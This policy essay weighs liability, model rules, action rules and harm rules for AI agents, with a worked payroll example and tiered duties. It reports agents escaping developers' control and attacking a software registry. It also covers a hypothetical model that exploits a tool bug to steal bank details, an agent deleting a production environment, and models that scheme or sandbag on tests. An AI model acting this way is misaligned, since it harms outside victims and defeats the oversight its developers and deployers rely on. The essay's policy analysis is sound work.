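Suppose a start-up's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If the start-up could pay at most $50 million, and there were a 50% chance that victims won compensation, its expected payment would be only $250,000 a year. It would have little financial reason to spend more than that each year on a safeguard, even one that would prevent all of the expected harm.

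The chance of tracing harm to whoever caused it may be well below half. According to California's complaint, as reported by Infobae, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but had told the public about 27 incidents. Not all of these harmed outsiders, but a victim can't sue over an incident without knowing who caused it.

Evidence of who is responsible for an attack can be thin. In May, an attack on RubyGems, the public software registry, involved hundreds of packages and forced the registry to pause new sign-ups. Outside researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", according to Dickinson Wright. A more careful attacker would have avoided such names. OpenAI says it is investigating.

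Actions are harder to trace when many agents share a task. Weinstock describes an agent that divides its work among thousands of others, so that no person can easily reconstruct the decisions afterwards. Anita Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to require systems for tracing agents' actions before serious harm occurs. Good action logs would raise *q* in the formula above, but only if victims or regulators could access them.

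Victims may also decide not to sue. Hugging Face chose not to, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. A company may want to keep a good relationship with a large AI developer or avoid years of litigation. State attorneys general can act even when a victim doesn't sue, which makes California's case more important than the damage to one company would suggest.

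Insurance could raise the amount a company can pay in damages. The panel that Keith describes discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that requires operators of American nuclear plants to carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident, up to a limit. An insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that tests agents in a poorly isolated sandbox. But insurers would have very little history on which to base their prices.

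Existing insurance policies protect victims better than they protect the companies that run agents. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible. But a company whose agent attacks somebody else can't assume its own cyber policy will pay. Its professional liability policy may require a wrongful act by the company, so a careful company that faced strict liability might not be covered.

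### The case for lighter rules

President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and many Republicans argue such regulation would help China. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. If lawsuits led American developers to stop testing powerful agents, competitors elsewhere might continue with fewer safeguards, and their agents could still harm Americans.

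Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. A sensible argument for this is that courts can look at what a company did in a particular case, while a legislature has to guess which precautions will matter in three years. Ohm also praised the flexibility of the common law at the hearing, although he wanted Congress to add strict liability. But Stanciuc notes that experts doubt whether current law covers rogue agents, so a policy that relies on lawsuits may need new legislation to work.

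McCabe writes in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that companies also say responsibility is hard to assign when models are unpredictable or openly available. This objection is fair for an open model that strangers have modified, but weaker for a company that runs its own model on its own computers. If a company already knows that its agents sometimes break into other systems, their unpredictability is a reason for more care.

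OpenAI's leaders have argued that society should adapt to AI as it adapted to cars, with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, and without stopping people from driving. The comparison supports broad access to agents, but it also supports liability, because carmakers must pay for injuries that defective cars cause.

Trump called the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound, as Krishnan reports. A public promise can still have legal consequences. In its suit, California claims that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive, and a company that signed the accord and then ignored it could face the same claim.

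## Should rules attach to the model, the action or the harm?

Lawmakers can set rules for a model before its release, for the actions an agent can take once it is in service, or for the harm it causes, as liability law does. Public debate often blurs these choices. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The media calls them all "AI legislation", whether they deal with deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue systems.

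Below, "model rules" are duties a developer must meet before it releases a model. "Action rules" limit what an agent can reach and do. "Harm rules" make somebody pay for damage after it occurs and let companies choose their own precautions.

### The case for model rules

A capable enough model may be dangerous whatever permissions one customer gives it, because another customer, or a thief, can give it more. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for regulating the most capable models. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University applied similar reasoning to cyberattacks in a paper of 16 November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Fusco argues that releasing such a model changes the threats everyone faces before anyone commits an offence or has an incident to report.

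Fusco would require developers to confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risks, and give some customers more access than others, but doesn't propose licences. These duties would apply only where a model has serious cyber capability and exposure is foreseeable. Fusco also wants the risk rating to cover the model as it will be deployed, so this rule, though attached to the model, already takes some account of access.

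Supporters of model rules usually rely on capability thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that each member of the industry body tests its models against thresholds and adds safeguards when a model crosses one. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber capability. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) reports that the company paused some internal development as a result. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers.

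In September, 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia, signed a call for mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign.

### The case for action rules

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that the same model output can be safe or dangerous depending on the setting. A phishing email may only tell someone about a deadline and ask them to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails at all. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

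They wrote mainly about people who misuse models, and say the argument applies less strongly to accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection. They also accept that models should refuse to produce some content, such as sexual images of children, in any setting.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested how well four models followed a bank's conduct rules, supports extending the argument to agents. With the same harness, the models' compliance differed by at most 7.7 percentage points. Changing the harness shifted two models' compliance by more than that, and also changed which model ranked best. A regulator that approved only the model would have missed much of what determined the agent's behaviour.

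*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to blanket claims that safety is or is not a model property, because some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system around it. This is a fair correction, since it makes little sense to ask thousands of deployers to work around a weakness that a developer can fix once in training.

### The case for harm rules

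*Vietare è comodo*, an Italian opinion article by Boccadutri, argues that governments should act on concrete harms as they emerge. It says that rules made in advance force companies to interpret prohibitions and officials to judge them case by case, while consumer, liability and competition law can already punish a system that deceives or discriminates. Boccadutri cites a Bank of Italy figure that only 11% of companies used AI at the end of 2024, and says many held back because they didn't know how to handle the rules. The figure alone doesn't show why companies held back, and some may have had no use for AI.

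Rules that attach to harm let a company choose whichever precaution works best for its own systems. An article on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, argues that the fear of lawsuits can make AI developers act more safely. But its authors see liability as secondary, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

Harm rules have a clear limit when the harm is catastrophic. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a model bill, would make leading developers strictly liable on the grounds that one failure could cause more loss than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. But if nobody can absorb the loss, compensation won't repair it, so the bill would have to work by deterrence. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability alone inadequate and in some respects "perverse", because society relies on developers to discover the risks.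 A developer that searches thoroughly for dangers may also produce evidence that a future claimant could use against it.

### Two cases at a payroll office

Suppose a company with 400 employees runs its payroll with an agent built on an old, weak model. The agent can edit every record and release every payment. A manager asks it to remove the 12 people who left in November, but it misreads a column of contract end dates, some of them months away, and removes 120 people. They receive no pay on Friday. The company sends the missing £300,000 on Monday, after some employees have already missed their rent.

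The same company also uses a very capable model, one that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, to answer questions about payslips. Its only tool opens the payslip of the employee who is asking. The tool has a bug that nobody knows about. While working on a question that the payslip can't answer, the model finds the bug, enters the payroll server and copies everyone's bank details to an outside service that it uses for calculations.

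| Case | Rule | Would it have prevented the harm? | Information needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, wide access | Model | No; the model is far below any threshold | What the model can do | Testing thousands of ordinary models, if the threshold were lower |
| | Action | Yes, if the person approving the change reads it | How many people the company paid last month | A few minutes in an unusual month |
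| | Harm | Only if the employer foresaw this kind of mistake | Who went unpaid | Missed rent, then compensation |
| Capable model, narrow access | Model | Probably, if it required strong isolation | What the model can do | Delay, and less access for harmless uses |
| | Action | Probably not; the tool already had minimal access | A flaw that nobody had found | Very little |
| | Harm | Only if the developer or employer expected to pay | Whose agent took the data | Stolen data that nobody can recall |

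For the payroll agent, the action rule could hold for approval any run that pays at least 5% fewer people than last month. With 400 employees, removing 12 is a 3% drop and would go through, while removing 120 is a 30% drop and would be held. People often approve requests without reading them, but a request to stop paying 120 employees is hard to misunderstand. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports a similar real case, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025. A limit on deletion would address that danger more directly than testing the capability of Kiro's model.

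The payslip assistant shows where action rules are weak. The company had followed least privilege, but its limits depended on software that the model could break, as happened with OpenAI's package server in July. Only someone who had tested the model would have known how likely it was to break the software.

The danger is also hard for any single customer to see. Suppose each deployment of the model has a one-in-a-million chance of a break-in each year. One company could reasonably ignore that risk, but across 500,000 independent deployments, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.999999^500,000, or about 39%. The developer and a regulator are better placed than any customer to act on that combined risk.

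But a rule attached to a model also affects customers whose use is harmless. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days. An office that used Fable only to explain payslips would have lost its assistant too. According to Recorded Future's *The Shift*, the government did not publicly identify a clear threshold by which Fable was riskier than comparable models.

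Rules that begin at release also miss accidents during development, including most of what happened in July. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating models or uses. Such a law could cover a company's internal tests as well as its products.

### Objections to action rules

Rules that attach to actions could burden agents that do little harm. If registering, logging and testing an agent cost £500 a year, a small business would give up a room-booking agent that saved it £400. This is a good argument for exempting agents that can't do much damage, but a weak argument against checking who can empty a payroll account.

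Specific rules also go out of date. If a law had required a person to approve every command from a coding agent, it would have mandated the less effective safeguard, since Anthropic's classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than its human testers refused. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that specific rules are easier to enforce, but broad principles adapt better and are less likely to encourage box-ticking. A legislature could require an effective independent check before an irreversible action and leave the method to technical standards.

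*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. These bodies might update their standards faster than a legislature could. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse, but this protection would weaken the pressure that rules based on harm put on them.

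Openly released models are harder to govern because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and run them without the developer's filters or monitoring. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out that banning such a model from the EU would mean policing a file that spreads freely across download sites in many countries. In its pessimistic scenario, an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos appears within 18 months, or by the end of 2027.

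Action rules can't stop a criminal who runs such a model at home. But they can bind the payroll company, which regulators can find and fine, and they can require its bank to delay suspicious payments, whatever software sent them. Model rules can bind the developer before release, but nobody can recall the file afterwards. A ban on open release would also hamper defenders such as Hugging Face, which used an open model to analyse the July attack.

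Finally, limits on actions may give deployers false confidence if the model is unsafe. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* reports evidence that leading models already engage in deception and scheming. A deployer that relied entirely on permissions might not notice a model looking for ways around them. But the same paper also lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and this could make a dangerous model look safe to a regulator. Neither pre-release tests nor permission checks are reliable enough to replace the other.

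### Why rules on conversation are still necessary

Suppose a chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to self-harm. Blocking tool calls or reducing the chatbot's access would not prevent this, because the harm comes from the conversation itself.

The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, addresses this kind of harm. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it on 30 April (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The amended text would create two offences (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026). A company could be fined up to $250,000 for making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. It could be fined the same amount for a chatbot that induces minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence.

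The bill would also ban minors from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or emotional bond. The original version required age checks for every chatbot account, but the committee limited the checks to companions. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, senators will have to introduce it again.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that age checks and blanket bans repeat ineffective social media policies, and prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. This is a serious objection to the age checks, which could require many adults to show identification, but a weaker one to the two offences, which target particular harms.

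States are already passing their own laws. New York's, which takes effect on 1 January, prohibits 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors, including flattery and encouraging secrecy. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck, who warns that several categories are broad or undefined. Rules on conversation can be harder to write than rules on payments, because software can compare two account numbers far more reliably than it can identify flattery.

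An AI companion that can also shop or send messages needs rules for both its conversation and its actions, because neither can replace the other. If a child uses it, for example, it may need a ban on flattery to make its conversation safer and a spending limit to stop it from emptying a parent's account.

### Rules that tighten with autonomy, access and irreversibility

A proportionate law would set stricter requirements for an agent the more freely it can choose its steps, the more access it has and the harder its effects are to undo. The table shows one way to grade these requirements.

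| Tier | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lists free meeting rooms | Ordinary law only |
| 1 | Drafts refunds for a clerk to send | A named owner and a log |
| 2 | Pays known suppliers, with time to cancel | Also isolation, monitoring and automatic checks before each payment |
| 3 | Runs a whole payroll | Also approval of unusual changes, and independent tests of the model and harness together |

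Permissions alone would put the payslip assistant in tier 1, since it only reads one person's record. To take account of the model, a regulator could set a minimum tier for each level of capability:

tier = max(*D*, *C*),

where *D* is the tier for the deployment and *C* is the minimum for the model. The payroll agent has *D* = 3 and *C* = 0, so it belongs in tier 3. The payslip assistant might have *D* = 1 and *C* = 2, which puts it in tier 2. The company would then have to isolate it, for example by giving it a copy of one payslip and no connection to the payroll server. The bug in the tool would no longer lead to everyone's bank details.

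A deployer can work out *D* from its own settings, but it needs the developer or an independent tester to supply *C*. Current rules don't ensure this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing capability thresholds set duties for developers but barely address who else may obtain the capability. It proposes using the same thresholds and tests to decide who gets access.

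*Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (Faroldi, 2026) argues that agents lack the defined purpose and limited set of foreseeable misuses that the EU's AI Act assumes. Grading agents by their permissions avoids part of this problem, because a company can list an agent's tools even if it can't predict every use. The list is less informative when it includes a tool as broad as a command line, so having such a tool should be enough to put an agent in a high tier.

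A company could also try to stay in a lower tier by splitting one powerful agent into several weaker ones. With payroll, one agent might edit the records and another release the payments. The regulator would have to rate the agents by what they can do together. That is difficult even in finance, where regulation is unusually thorough. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), existing rules cover a lender's model, the reasons it gives and the decision, but no rule covers a company that gives its trading authority to an agent that calls other agents.
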